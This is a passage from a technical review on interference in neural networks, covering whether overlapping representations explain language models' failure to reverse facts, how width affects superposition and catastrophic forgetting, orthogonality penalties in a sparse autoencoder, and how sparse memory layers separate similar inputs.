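None of these results requires the names to be similar. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of similarity. It uses about 12,000 human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, bacterium or mineral, and compares them with 200 of the most popular first names in the United States. If a model recognizes the popular names more reliably, that could be because they are common rather than because they are distinctive. A better control would be equally rare names that are not one letter away from such a term.

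These errors are also hard to blame on overlap in general. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* finds that overshadowing gets worse as models grow, whereas Hu and colleagues found that most facts overlap less in larger models. Overlap between the few closest pairs could still contribute, because it doesn't necessarily shrink with size. To test this, researchers would have to measure the overlap between the correct entity and the one the model named instead, then reduce it and see whether the answer changes.

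## Does interference explain why models fail to reverse a fact?

Wang and Sun propose two causes for the reversal curse, entanglement and inconsistency. Only entanglement, which mixes up the representations of different people, is a form of interference. Inconsistency is closer to the opposite problem, because the model represents one person in two separate ways. When a language model reads "Mary Stone", it forms a representation of her in its lower layers, and when it is about to write her name, it forms another in its upper layers. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" links the lower-layer representation of Tom Smith to the upper-layer representation of Mary Stone. The reversed question needs a link from the lower-layer representation of Mary Stone to the upper-layer representation of Tom Smith. If each person's two representations are unconnected, learning the first link doesn't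 help the model learn the second.

People rarely have this trouble. In Wang and Sun's example, a reader who comes across Paris once as an Olympic host and once as the centre of the French Revolution recognizes the same city. They think transformers have no built-in way to do this, because a concept can be represented in many parts of the network and new concepts keep appearing. Using the same embeddings to read and predict tokens, as some models do, didn't help in their experiments, perhaps because it connects single tokens rather than whole names.

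Their results suggest that inconsistency is the larger obstacle. Models that predicted names token by token failed completely, even with a memory layer that kept the entities apart. Models that predicted concept vectors reversed many facts even though the names overlapped, so overlap alone doesn't explain the failure. Several other accounts of the reversal curse don't rely on interference.

### A one-layer model in which nobody overlaps

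Ma and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can fail to reverse facts even when no two entities overlap. Take N married couples, with training facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Each person's input vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the overlap between any two people is 0. The relation "husband" has a vector of the same kind. "Wife" never occurs in the forward facts, and Ma and colleagues assume that its vector is the negative of the one for "husband". They also fix the attention so that the person and the relation count equally. The score of a possible answer y is then

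score(y) = ½ z_yᵀW(z_person + z_relation)

where each z is an input vector and W is the product of two trained matrices. Four blocks of W link people to people:

| | Model reads a woman | Model reads a man |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a woman | Links to herself | Links from husband to wife |
| Model predicts a man | Links from wife to husband | Links to himself |

Training on the forward facts strengthens the links in the lower left block, from each wife to her husband. Answering the reversed questions requires the links in the upper right block, but training doesn't strengthen those because no man ever appears as an input. Ma and colleagues show that all the women get the same score for the question "Who is Bob's wife?", so the margin (the correct answer's score minus a wrong answer's) is zero for every other woman.

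Their proof relies on an earlier result about gradient descent. Among all the weights that fit the data, training tends towards those for which W has the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when a few shared patterns account for most of the matrix. For a single couple, let f and m be the links from Alice and Bob to themselves, l the link from Alice to Bob, and g the link from Bob to Alice. The nuclear norm of these four numbers, arranged as in the table, is

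√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

The forward fact requires l to be at least 1. With l = 1 and f = m = 0, the norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g = 0. Storing the reversed link would therefore increase the norm.

Adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which Ma and colleagues call an identity bridge, requires f and m to be at least 1 as well. If f, l and m are all 1, the norm is about 2.24 when g = 0 and 2 when g = 1, so storing the reversed link now gives a smaller norm than leaving it out. The full problem has other terms, but Ma and colleagues prove that g stays positive and that the correct wife gets the highest score. When they trained such a model on ten pairs, its weights matched the theory and it answered every reversed question correctly.

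A worked example shows what the assumption about "wife" contributes. One set of weights that fits the forward facts and the identity statements, with g = 1, gives these scores, leaving out the factor of ½:

| Question | Alice | Bob | Other women | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's name | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Alice's husband | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob's name | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
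| Bob's wife | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The vector for "husband" adds 1 to every man's score and subtracts 1 from every woman's. The vector for "wife" is its negative, so it does the opposite without any training. If the vector for "wife" were zero instead, "Bob's wife" would get the same scores as "Bob's name", and the model would answer "Bob". Assuming that the two vectors are opposites therefore gives the model knowledge that Wang and Sun's models had to learn from other entities. Ma and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that relations often correspond to roughly linear directions in trained embeddings.

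In this example, the identity bridge works by creating overlap. The weights from Alice and from Bob differ only in a part common to all the women and a part common to all the men. The two spouses share a representation, and the relation determines which of them the model names. The bridge also connects Bob as an input to Bob as an output, the connection Wang and Sun think is missing. The theorem is therefore compatible with inconsistency as a cause, though it doesn't require entanglement.

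### The identity bridge in a language model

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples with real first names. For each couple, the training data contained three kinds of statement, in the form of questions and answers:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

They then tested whether the model could name Bob's wife. Over three random seeds, it answered nearly 50% of these questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. Guessing among the 100 wives would be right 1% of the time. The results for parents and children were similar.

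The second statement is the reversed fact with a description in place of Bob's name, which makes the result less surprising. The model still has to connect "Alice's husband" with "Bob", but it has already learned to answer a question about a wife with "Alice". With the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts.

A pretrained model can complete the plain statement by copying the name from the question, without changing what it has stored about Alice. Ma and colleagues found signs of such copying. Early in training, the models almost always named Bob as his own wife. Those trained on the plain statements still did so about 60% of the time at the end. The one-layer model makes the same mistake when "wife" has a zero vector.

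The more successful wording may work because overlap between representations helps the model. The model learns that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob. If this leads it to represent the two phrases similarly, what it learns about the wife of one also applies to the other. Ma and colleagues compare this to a model that learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then infers that another resident of Japan speaks it too.

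Success also depended on name length. The model reversed nearly all the facts when the names were one-token numbers such as "34", about half when they had two tokens, and about 10% when they had three. Longer names have more chances to overlap, so entanglement could contribute to this decline. But the model also has to get every token of a longer name right, and it may have more trouble representing the name consistently. Ma and colleagues didn't vary how many people shared each token, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

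The 50% figure also depends on weight decay. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The theory gives a reason to expect some sensitivity, because weight decay favours a small nuclear norm. The result is a best case, and most developers would get lower accuracy by adding such statements to their data.

### Training a model to predict both names

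Ordinary left-to-right training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" teaches a model to predict Mary Stone from Tom Smith, but not the reverse. Masked language modelling teaches both directions because it hides random tokens and trains the network to fill them in from the words on either side. A left-to-right model can get similar training if a copy of the sentence with "Tom Smith" blanked out comes before the complete sentence, because the model then has to predict his name after reading hers.

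Coda-Forno and colleagues compared these methods on four benchmarks. Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on the reversed questions, while both alternatives did better. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source entity, meaning the one that comes first in the trained statement. On three of the benchmarks, this produced a clear result:

| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right model with a blanked copy | Source entity never hidden |
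|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

If Tom Smith's name is always visible, the model never has to predict it from Mary Stone's. Models could therefore reverse a fact only if they were trained to predict the source entity. Even this wasn't always enough for masked language modelling, which worked reliably on the artificial facts only when training sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target.

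Most of the other facts in these experiments appeared in both directions. The artificial benchmark had 40,000 sequences, and training left out only the 200 reversed facts used for testing, but next-token training still failed on it. Wang and Sun's models with one embedding per entity learned the reversal rule from similar data, but they trained for three million steps on several times as many entities. A left-to-right model can therefore learn the rule from seeing many reversed examples, but it doesn't always.

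Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the successful models stored each fact once, in a form usable in either direction. They recorded hidden-unit activity at the point where the model produces its answer, for 20 facts and their reversals. The patterns for the two directions remained far apart. They then subtracted each fact's pattern from its reversal's and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the results from the differences between other pairs of facts. For the left-to-right models, the classifier couldn't distinguish a fact and its reversal from two unrelated facts. For masked language modelling, it mainly failed to distinguish reversals from other facts about the same source.

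These results suggest that the models stored the two directions separately. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two questions have different answers, and the patterns that produce "Tom Smith" and "Mary Stone" could differ even if the network retrieved both names from one shared record. Coda-Forno and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear classifier could miss a nonlinear connection.

### How an answer can carry over to another word order

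Predicting a hidden name at the start of a sentence is still not the same as predicting it at the end. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains how learning the first can help with the second. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks, in any order. In a one-layer version, a visible token B at position j contributes

α_ij Y_AB

to the score of token A for a blank at position i. The number Y_AB measures how strongly B supports A, wherever the two tokens stand. The attention weight α_ij determines how much of that support reaches the blank.

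Training a model to fill in the blank in "___ is B" with A increases Y_AB, the same number the model uses to answer "B is ___". Training it to predict B from A increases a different number, Y_BA. A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" is trained only to predict B from A. The paper describes an earlier proof by Hanlin Zhu and others (2024) that such training strengthens the weight from A to B in a one-layer model but not the weight from B to A.

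A test of the theory used pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", with the lower-case letter always first in training. When the order was reversed, a one-layer diffusion model recovered the missing letter 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model never did. Each letter was a separate token, so shared name tokens can't explain why the left-to-right model failed.

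Changing only how the diffusion model encoded position greatly changed its reversed accuracy. On sequences of ten tokens, accuracy was 11.5% when the model added a position vector to each token, because this made the stored support depend on the token's position. Accuracy was 43.1% with rotary encoding, which affects only attention and is used by most current language models. It was 99.8% with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance. The letters overlapped by the same amount in all three versions, so the differences came from how well the model could use what it had stored.

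The same pattern appeared more weakly in LLaDA, a large diffusion language model. Researchers fine-tuned it on facts about parents and children stated in only one direction. The probability of the correct answer to the reversed questions rose during training, but stayed lower than for the forward questions. The theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or how it avoids reversing relations that may hold in only one direction, such as "Tom admires Mary".

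Even diffusion models seem to need separate entries for the two directions. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models combine whichever name is visible with the wording of the relation, then look up the fact at that name. Editing facts by writing one entry for the forward direction and at least one for the reverse raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B, and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. An edit changes a few chosen layers, so ordinary training could still connect the two directions in ways that an edit does not.

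### Overlapping names in the trained order

The experiments with letters and one-layer models had no overlapping names. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial families whose members had heavily overlapping names. Each name had a first, middle and last part, each drawn from a pool of 100 tokens. The 500 test families alone had at least 1,000 members, so each token appeared in the names of at least ten people on average, about as many as in Wang and Sun's usual setting.

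For most families, the training text gave both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For the test families, it gave only the first. Zhu and colleagues then compared two kinds of question:

- "Who is the son of A?" uses a relation that the text never stated for this family, but runs from A to B, as in training.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the stated relation, but runs from B to A.

With suitable training, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind correctly but did far worse on the second. They had therefore learned that the two relations are inverses, and could apply this to people with overlapping names, but had trouble when the order changed. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, even though they have no separate inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text described in both orders. A diffusion model also showed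 almost no gap.

This is strong evidence that overlap alone doesn't cause the failure, because both kinds of question involve the same names. Overlap could still damage the link from B to A more than the link from A to B, because further training repairs only the links needed to predict the training text. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the number of name tokens, so their results don't show whether less overlap would have improved the reversed answers.

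They conclude that the main cause is left-to-right prediction. But Wang and Sun's models with one embedding per entity reversed facts well, even though they also predicted from left to right. So left-to-right prediction must combine with something else to cause the failure, such as the need to recognize and write names made of several tokens.

One of Zhu and colleagues' other results could involve interference. When they increased the number of training families to 200,000, accuracy on the first kind of question fell below 5%. More people then shared each name token, but the model also had many more facts to store. They attribute the drop to limited capacity, and adding layers helped considerably. In Wang and Sun's concept-vector models, however, adding layers made reversal worse.

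### What the experiments can rule out

The experiments differ in whether names share tokens and whether the model sees other facts in both directions:

| Set-up | Shared name tokens | Other facts in both directions | Result on reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding per entity | No | Yes | MRR about 0.95 |
| Two-token names, predicted token by token | Yes | Yes | 0.0% accuracy |
| Two-token names, predicted as concept vectors | Yes | Yes | MRR 0.230 to 0.864 |
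| One-layer model of couples, forward facts only | No | No | No preference for the correct wife |
| Letter pairs, left to right | No | No | 0% accuracy |

The couples and the letter pairs show that reversal can fail without overlapping names, but they don't refute Wang and Sun, whose models saw both directions of every fact about the training entities. Each test entity also appeared in six training facts, one for each pair of relations. The direction of each fact was random, so only about one test entity in 64 never appeared as a subject. In the one-layer model's training data, no husband ever appeared as a subject. Those data provided no reason to learn the reversed link, so the model's failure doesn't explain why models fail when the data do provide one.

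Wang and Sun's models could reverse facts when each entity had one embedding, so left-to-right prediction doesn't always prevent reversal. Their concept-vector models could do so even with overlapping names. The models that predicted names token by token failed completely, but this doesn't identify a cause, because using names simultaneously introduced overlap, possible inconsistency and the need to write several tokens.

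Interference is therefore unlikely to be the main reason ordinary language models fail to reverse facts. It may still limit how well they reverse facts once training has connected the two roles of each entity. The best evidence for this comes from Wang and Sun's concept-vector experiments, in which reversal got worse as more people shared each name token.

A better test would vary overlap and the training objective independently. Researchers could give every entity a two-token name and set the multiplicity to 1, 10 or 20. At a multiplicity of 1, no two entities would share a token. At each level, they would train the same transformer in three ways: ordinary next-token prediction, next-token prediction with blanked copies, and prediction of concept vectors. The facts, the number of layers and the share of facts given in both directions would stay the same.

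With 80,000 entities, a multiplicity of 1 requires 160,000 different name tokens, compared with 8,000 at a multiplicity of 20. Each token would occur less often at a multiplicity of 1, which could itself slow learning. Researchers would therefore need to compare models that have learned the forward facts equally well. They should also measure the probability each model assigns to the correct name, because models with zero accuracy can still differ in that probability.

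If ordinary training still failed at a multiplicity of 1, shared names could not be the cause. If reducing multiplicity helped under all three objectives, overlap would be a general obstacle to reversal. If it helped only the concept-vector models, the harm from overlap would probably depend on their contrastive loss.

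## How far extra width reduces interference

Widening a network can reduce overlap between concept representations. More dimensions provide more directions at right angles to each other, and even randomly chosen patterns overlap less. How much this helps depends on the cause of the overlap.

### Random overlap and shared tokens

Two random vectors of length one in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. Rotating both so that the first lies along an axis doesn't change their overlap, which then equals one coordinate of the second. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so the squared overlap averages 1/m. Wang and Sun compared models with hidden states of 768 and 1,280 dimensions. The typical random overlap is 0.036 at the smaller width and 0.028 at the larger, a drop of 23%. Halving the overlap found at 768 dimensions would take four times the width, or 3,072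 dimensions.

Overlap from a shared token doesn't shrink in this way. Suppose a network represents each name as the sum of two token vectors, scaled to length one. Let t, s and b be the vectors for "Tom", "Smith" and "Baker", each of length one and at right angles to the others. The overlap between Tom Smith and Tom Baker is then

(t + s)/√2 · (t + b)/√2 = 1/2

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the result. Thousands of token vectors can't all be exactly at right angles in 768 dimensions, so the real cosines scatter around 0.5 by about 0.02. Extra width narrows the scatter but leaves the average at 0.5.

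Small overlaps with many people can add up to more interference than large overlaps with a few. In Wang and Sun's usual data, Tom Smith shares a token with 18 people and shares none with about 80,000. If everyone's gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, then over a full pass through the data the 18 people move Tom Smith's representation about 2.1 times as far as his own gradient does, at both 768 and 1,280 dimensions. The other 80,000 move it about 10 times as far as his own gradient does at 768 dimensions and about 8 times as far at 1,280.

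Two of Wang and Sun's results suggest that shared tokens nevertheless do more harm than crowding. Raising the multiplicity from 10 to 20 increases the first figure only from 2.1 to 3.1 and hardly affects the second, yet the deeper models' scores on reversed facts fell to near zero. And in the models with one embedding per entity, crowding did little harm. Wang and Sun kept the hidden state at 768 dimensions and increased the number of entities from 4,000 to 160,000. The mean reciprocal rank rose from about 0.82 to between 0.96 and 0.98 at three of the four depths, and fell from 0.89 to 0.86 at the fourth. But the extra entities also provided more examples of the reversal rule, which could have hidden some harm from crowding.

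The activation patterns in Wang and Sun's formula come after the MLP's nonlinear step, which adds overlap. If this step sets negative numbers to zero, none of the products in the dot product are negative, so they can't cancel. In a wide layer with random weights, two names have a cosine of about 0.32 if they share no token and about 0.61 if they share one. Neither figure falls as the layer gets wider. The overlap of 0.32 moves everyone's representation in roughly the same way, so it does less to confuse one person with another.

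All these figures are for idealized networks, and training can change them. A wider MLP has room for more hidden units that respond to "Tom" and "Smith" together but to neither alone. Extra width could therefore reduce even the overlap from shared tokens, if training produces such units.

### A wider model on the reversal task

Wang and Sun tested the effect of width in the models that predict concept vectors. They widened the hidden state from 768 to 1,280 dimensions and raised the number of attention heads from 12 to 20, which kept each head at 64 dimensions. The wider models were better at reversing facts, but Wang and Sun describe the gains as incremental.

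The arithmetic suggests a small gain, whichever kind of overlap matters more. Widening the hidden state by two thirds would remove less than a quarter of the overlap if most of it were random, and might remove none if shared tokens were the problem. The gain may not come from lower overlap at all, because the same widening gives each layer of a standard transformer about 2.8 times as many weights, so the model can also store more.

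Wang and Sun argue that a lack of storage doesn't explain the remaining errors. Their two-layer recognition module at the larger width has about 61.1 million effective parameters, but it did much worse than their version with a memory layer, which has 61.4 million. This suggests that the arrangement of the parameters matters more than their number. But the comparison covers only one increase in width, and they don't report how much the overlap changed. By testing several widths at each multiplicity, they could have checked whether extra width helps less when more people share each name.

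### Loss and width in language models

Width has a clearer benefit for reading concepts. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* argues that larger language models make better predictions partly because their features interfere less. Its main experiment uses a version of the toy model of superposition with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

In that model, the loss from interference is roughly proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions. If a network of width m represents far more than m features and spreads their directions evenly, the squared overlaps are about 1/m. The loss should then also fall as 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it.

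The toy models behaved this way in strong superposition, where the network represents all the features. The paper fits the loss to 1/mᵃ and finds an exponent a of 1.01, 1.0 or 0.89, depending on how quickly frequency falls from the most common feature to the rarest.

Extra width reduces interference less during learning than during reading. The unwanted term in Wang and Sun's formula is proportional to the overlap, while the reading error is proportional to the square of the overlap. Doubling the width therefore halves the reading error from random overlap but cuts the unwanted movement during learning by only 29%.

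The 1/m law fails when the network doesn't represent some features, as happened in the toy models under strong weight decay. Most of their loss then came from the missing features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). For example, if α is 1.2, doubling the width m reduces the loss by only about 13%.

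The law also fails in strong superposition when a few features are much more common than the others. When α is above about 1.5, the loss falls faster than 1/m, with an exponent of roughly 2(α − 1). The paper found this rule by experiment and can explain it only in part. It proposes that the network can give small overlaps to about m²/2 features, and that these are the most common ones. The rest have large overlaps that may hardly shrink as the network gets wider.

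Rare entities could therefore gain little from extra width even when the average loss falls quickly. With m = 4,096 dimensions, m²/2 is about 8.4 million. That is far more than the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, but it may not be enough for every person, place and thing in the training text.

### What the exponent can show

The paper also tested its prediction on four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treated each token as a feature. A token's direction is its row in the output matrix, which converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The mean squared overlap between these rows roughly followed 1/m, but the data were noisy, and the researchers didn't fit a line to them.

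They did fit the models' loss on four collections of text, using

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

C and a are the same for all models, while L₀ is a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. L₀ covers loss that width can't remove, such as the uncertainty about which word comes next. The best fit gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. With that exponent, doubling the width reduces the first term by 47%.

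An exponent close to 1 fits the superposition account, but it is weak evidence that interference causes the loss. Another theory also predicts that loss falls as 1/m, because it assumes that many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, which average out as the network gets wider. The researchers think that theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. The wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, which complicates the interpretation. The researchers assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they don't test this.

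The overlaps in the output matrix don't show that overlap causes the loss either. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the pattern could appear even if training had done nothing to reduce interference. To show causation, researchers would have to change the overlap in a language model without changing its width.

The average overlap can also fall while some pairs stay close together. Suppose each of 80,000 names has an overlap of 0.5 with 18 similar names and a random overlap with the rest. Widening the hidden state from m = 768 to m = 4,096 dimensions reduces the mean squared overlap from 0.00136 to 0.00030, nearly as fast as 1/m, but similar names such as Tom Smith and Tom Baker still overlap by 0.5. Hu and colleagues similarly found that most facts in trained models overlapped less as the models grew, but a few pairs with matching name endings remained merged.

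The width a network needs also depends on how it reads its features. In theoretical models described by Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to k² to recover every possible combination of k nonzero features. Sparse optimization, which searches for a small set of features that explains the hidden vector, can do this with a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of features present at once therefore nearly quadruples the width needed for the linear map, but only about doubles it for sparse optimization. A transformer's MLP layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinear function, so it can't carry out sparse optimization in one step.

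### Width and forgetting

Continual learning researchers measure interference during learning more directly. They train a network on several tasks in turn and, for each task except the last, subtract the network's final accuracy on that task from its best accuracy on it. They call the average difference, in percentage points, average forgetting.

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that wider networks forgot much less. On one benchmark, Rotated MNIST, which has five tasks that each show handwritten digits at a different angle, their widest network forgot roughly as little as a network with 32 units per layer that also rehearsed a small store of old examples. Adding layers didn't help, and sometimes made forgetting worse.

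*On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (Guha and Lakshman, 2024) extended the test to 65,536 hidden units and to rotated pictures of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs.

| Study | Images | Increase in width | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Digits | 32 to 2,048 units | 36.9 to 26.7 |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | 100 kinds of object, in 20 tasks | 8 times | 37.3 to 29.4 |
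| Guha and Lakshman | Digits | 32 to 2,048 units | 37.7 to 31.2 |
| Guha and Lakshman | Digits | 2,048 to 65,536 units | 31.2 to 26.7 |
| Guha and Lakshman | Clothing | 32 to 65,536 units | 46.0 to 44.6 |
| Guha and Lakshman | House numbers | 20 times | 43.8 to 40.1 |
| Guha and Lakshman | Traffic signs | 20 times | 45.6 to 40.9 |

On the digits, each doubling of the width reduced forgetting by about one point until the network had 32,768 units, after which forgetting stopped falling. Each added unit therefore helped less as the network grew. Adding 32 units to a network of 32 reduced forgetting by 1.7 points, while adding 16,384 units to a network of 16,384 reduced it by 1.3. On the clothing images, width made almost no difference.

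The results for house numbers and traffic signs in the table come from convolutional networks, which are designed for images. But in simpler networks with two or three hidden layers, more width increased forgetting on the house numbers.

The two studies also got different results on the digits. Up to 2,048 units, Mirzadeh and colleagues found a drop of 10.2 points, and Guha and Lakshman found one of 6.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose the best training settings for each width, while Guha and Lakshman kept them fixed, which may explain part of the difference.

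Mirzadeh and colleagues explain the benefit of width through the gradients of the tasks. If a small training step reduces the loss on a new task, L₂, the loss on an old task, L₁, changes by about

−η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂

where η is the learning rate and each ∇ is a gradient over all the network's weights. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the old task. They found that the angles between the tasks' gradients were closer to 90° in wider networks. Part of this may be simple geometry, because a wider network has more weights, and random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions. Forgetting also depends on the lengths of the gradients, which the angles leave out.

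Guha and Lakshman start from the observation that weights move less, relative to their size, when a wider network is trained. They assume that this relative movement shrinks as W^(−β), where W is the number of hidden units and β depends on the data. Under that assumption, they prove an upper limit on how much the network's outputs for an old task can change, and this limit also shrinks as W^(−β).

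Their measurements of how far the weights moved gave a β of about 0.31 for the digits and 0.12 for the clothing. Going from 32 to 65,536 units should therefore lower the limit by about 91% for the digits and 60% for the clothing, but actual forgetting fell by only 29% and 3%. These results show that the theory is a poor guide to how much width will help. They don't refute it, because an upper limit can be far above the real value and forgetting measures accuracy rather than changes in output.

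The similarity of the tasks may explain some of the variation. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) analyse a simplified network in which only the last layer changes during the second task. They prove that the change in the network's answers on the first task is at most the product of the learning rate, the overlap between the two tasks' features and the size of the second task's gradients, so the network forgets nothing if there is no overlap. But overlap doesn't always cause forgetting, since training again on the same task does no harm. Ramasesh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is worst when tasks are moderately similar. This agrees with Holton and colleagues' experiment on plant positions, where networks forgot the first rule when the second differed from it by 30° but not when it differed by 180°.

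In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks. It forgot less when it next learned two other kinds of object than when it learned two kinds of animal. In another, a network first learned two kinds of object and two kinds of animal together. Learning more objects then reduced its accuracy on the original objects more than on the animals. They attribute the difference to the initial training, which required only the second network to represent animals and objects differently.

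This suggests that what a network has already learned can matter as much as its width. Extra width reduces chance overlap between unrelated features, but it may do little to reduce interference between tasks that depend on the same features. The digit, clothing and house-number tasks all use rotated images, but networks may need different amounts of shared structure to recognize each kind.

In Guha and Lakshman's experiments, sharing fewer units between tasks reduced forgetting much more than adding units did. When each task used only a random 10% of the hidden units, average forgetting on the digits at a width of 16,384 fell from 27.9 points to 0.2. But this method needs a label for each task to select the right units, and a language model doesn't get such a label with a question.

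All three studies trained fairly small networks on image tasks, one after another, so their results are more relevant to adding new facts to an already trained language model than to its original training on mixed data.

### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

Developers can also try to reduce overlap without adding width. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried this in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with a 2,304-dimensional hidden state. They used a sparse autoencoder that rebuilt each token's hidden state from only 20 of the 65,536 feature directions in its dictionary.

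They first trained the autoencoder with a penalty on overlap,

λ Σ (fᵢ·fⱼ)²

where fᵢ and fⱼ are two feature directions, the sum covers all pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, they applied it to a random 1,024 features at each step. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, and fine-tuned the rest of the model to work with it. Everything the later layers received had to pass through the autoencoder.

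No penalty can put 65,536 directions all at right angles to each other in 2,304 dimensions. The smallest possible root-mean-square overlap is 0.0205, only slightly below the 0.0208 of random directions. A penalty can therefore make a real difference only by removing overlap that the features acquired during training, which extra width may leave in place.

Miller and colleagues tested whether they could change one feature without disturbing the others. They found 12 features that each stood for a man's first name, and took 30 math word problems about men. While the model solved a problem about Mike, for example, they switched off the "Mike" feature and switched on the feature for another name. Swapping each name for each of the other 11 in all 30 problems gave 3,960 tests.

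The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared, with or without the penalty. The model's accuracy on the mathematics didn't change significantly in these tests or on ordinary problems.

Other measures improved less. An ideal swap would change the name and leave the rest of the answer alone, so Miller and colleagues also measured how much of the original wording survived, and how far the set of active features changed:

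| Penalty λ | Share of original wording kept | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty was slightly better than no penalty on both measures. The two weaker ones also reduced overlap but were worse than no penalty, so less overlap didn't always mean less disturbance. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the weaker penalties are inconclusive.

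Accuracy on word problems, which didn't change, is also a lenient test. The answer doesn't depend on whether the problem is about Mike or someone else, so a model could mix up many facts about the two men and still get the arithmetic right. The comparison also can't show whether the autoencoder itself lowers accuracy, since the version without a penalty had one too. Each version took about 8 hours to train the autoencoder and 16 hours to adapt the language model, on four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

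The penalty also applies equally to useful and accidental overlap, which could make it harder for the model to apply what it learns about one surgeon to another. Testing the model on math word problems wouldn't reveal this.

Miller and colleagues changed the model's activations while keeping its weights fixed, so their experiment tests interference during reading. To test interference during learning, one could fine-tune the versions with and without the penalty on new facts about one name, then compare how much their answers about the other eleven names change.

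## How far sparse, separate memory reduces interference, and what it costs

A network can also reduce overlap by using fewer of its units for each input. Learning a concept then changes fewer weights, so two concepts are less likely to change the same ones. Memory layers take this idea furthest. They can have a million or more slots, and each input uses perhaps a hundred of them.

### Why sparse activity separates similar inputs

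Suppose a hidden unit is active only when its total input exceeds a threshold t. Two similar names, such as Tom Smith and Tom Baker, give each unit similar but not identical inputs, X and Y. The share of Tom Smith's active units that are also active for Tom Baker is

P(Y > t | X > t) = P(X > t and Y > t) / P(X > t)

Assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5. If half the units are active, t is at the mean, and the chance that a unit is active for both names is 1/4 + arcsin(0.5)/2π, or 1/3. Dividing by 1/2 gives a share of 67%. If only 1% of units are active, the share falls to 13%:

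| Units active for each input | Shared at correlation 0 | Shared at correlation 0.5 | Shared at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 54% |

The share falls because only units with unusually strong inputs pass a high threshold. At 1% activity, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the units active for Tom Smith have an average input of 2.67. If the inputs for the two names have a correlation of 0.5, the same units have an average input of only 1.33 for Tom Baker, so most of them stay off.

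This is pattern separation, which the hippocampus performs in the theory of complementary learning systems. French used the same principle in 1991 to reduce forgetting. His training procedure strengthened the most active hidden units and weakened the rest, which made the codes sparser.

Even with sparse activity, similar names are still more likely to interfere than unrelated ones, because a 13% share of active units is 13 times what chance would produce. Sparsity also reduces useful overlap, as the last column of the table shows. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 might be the same person in two different sentences. At 1% activity, they share only about half of their active units, so less of what the network learns from one sentence carries over to the other.

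### How a memory layer works

A memory layer replaces an MLP layer with a large table. Each slot i in the table has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both lists of adjustable numbers. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, describe how such a layer processes a hidden state x:

1. It multiplies x by a matrix to produce a query q.
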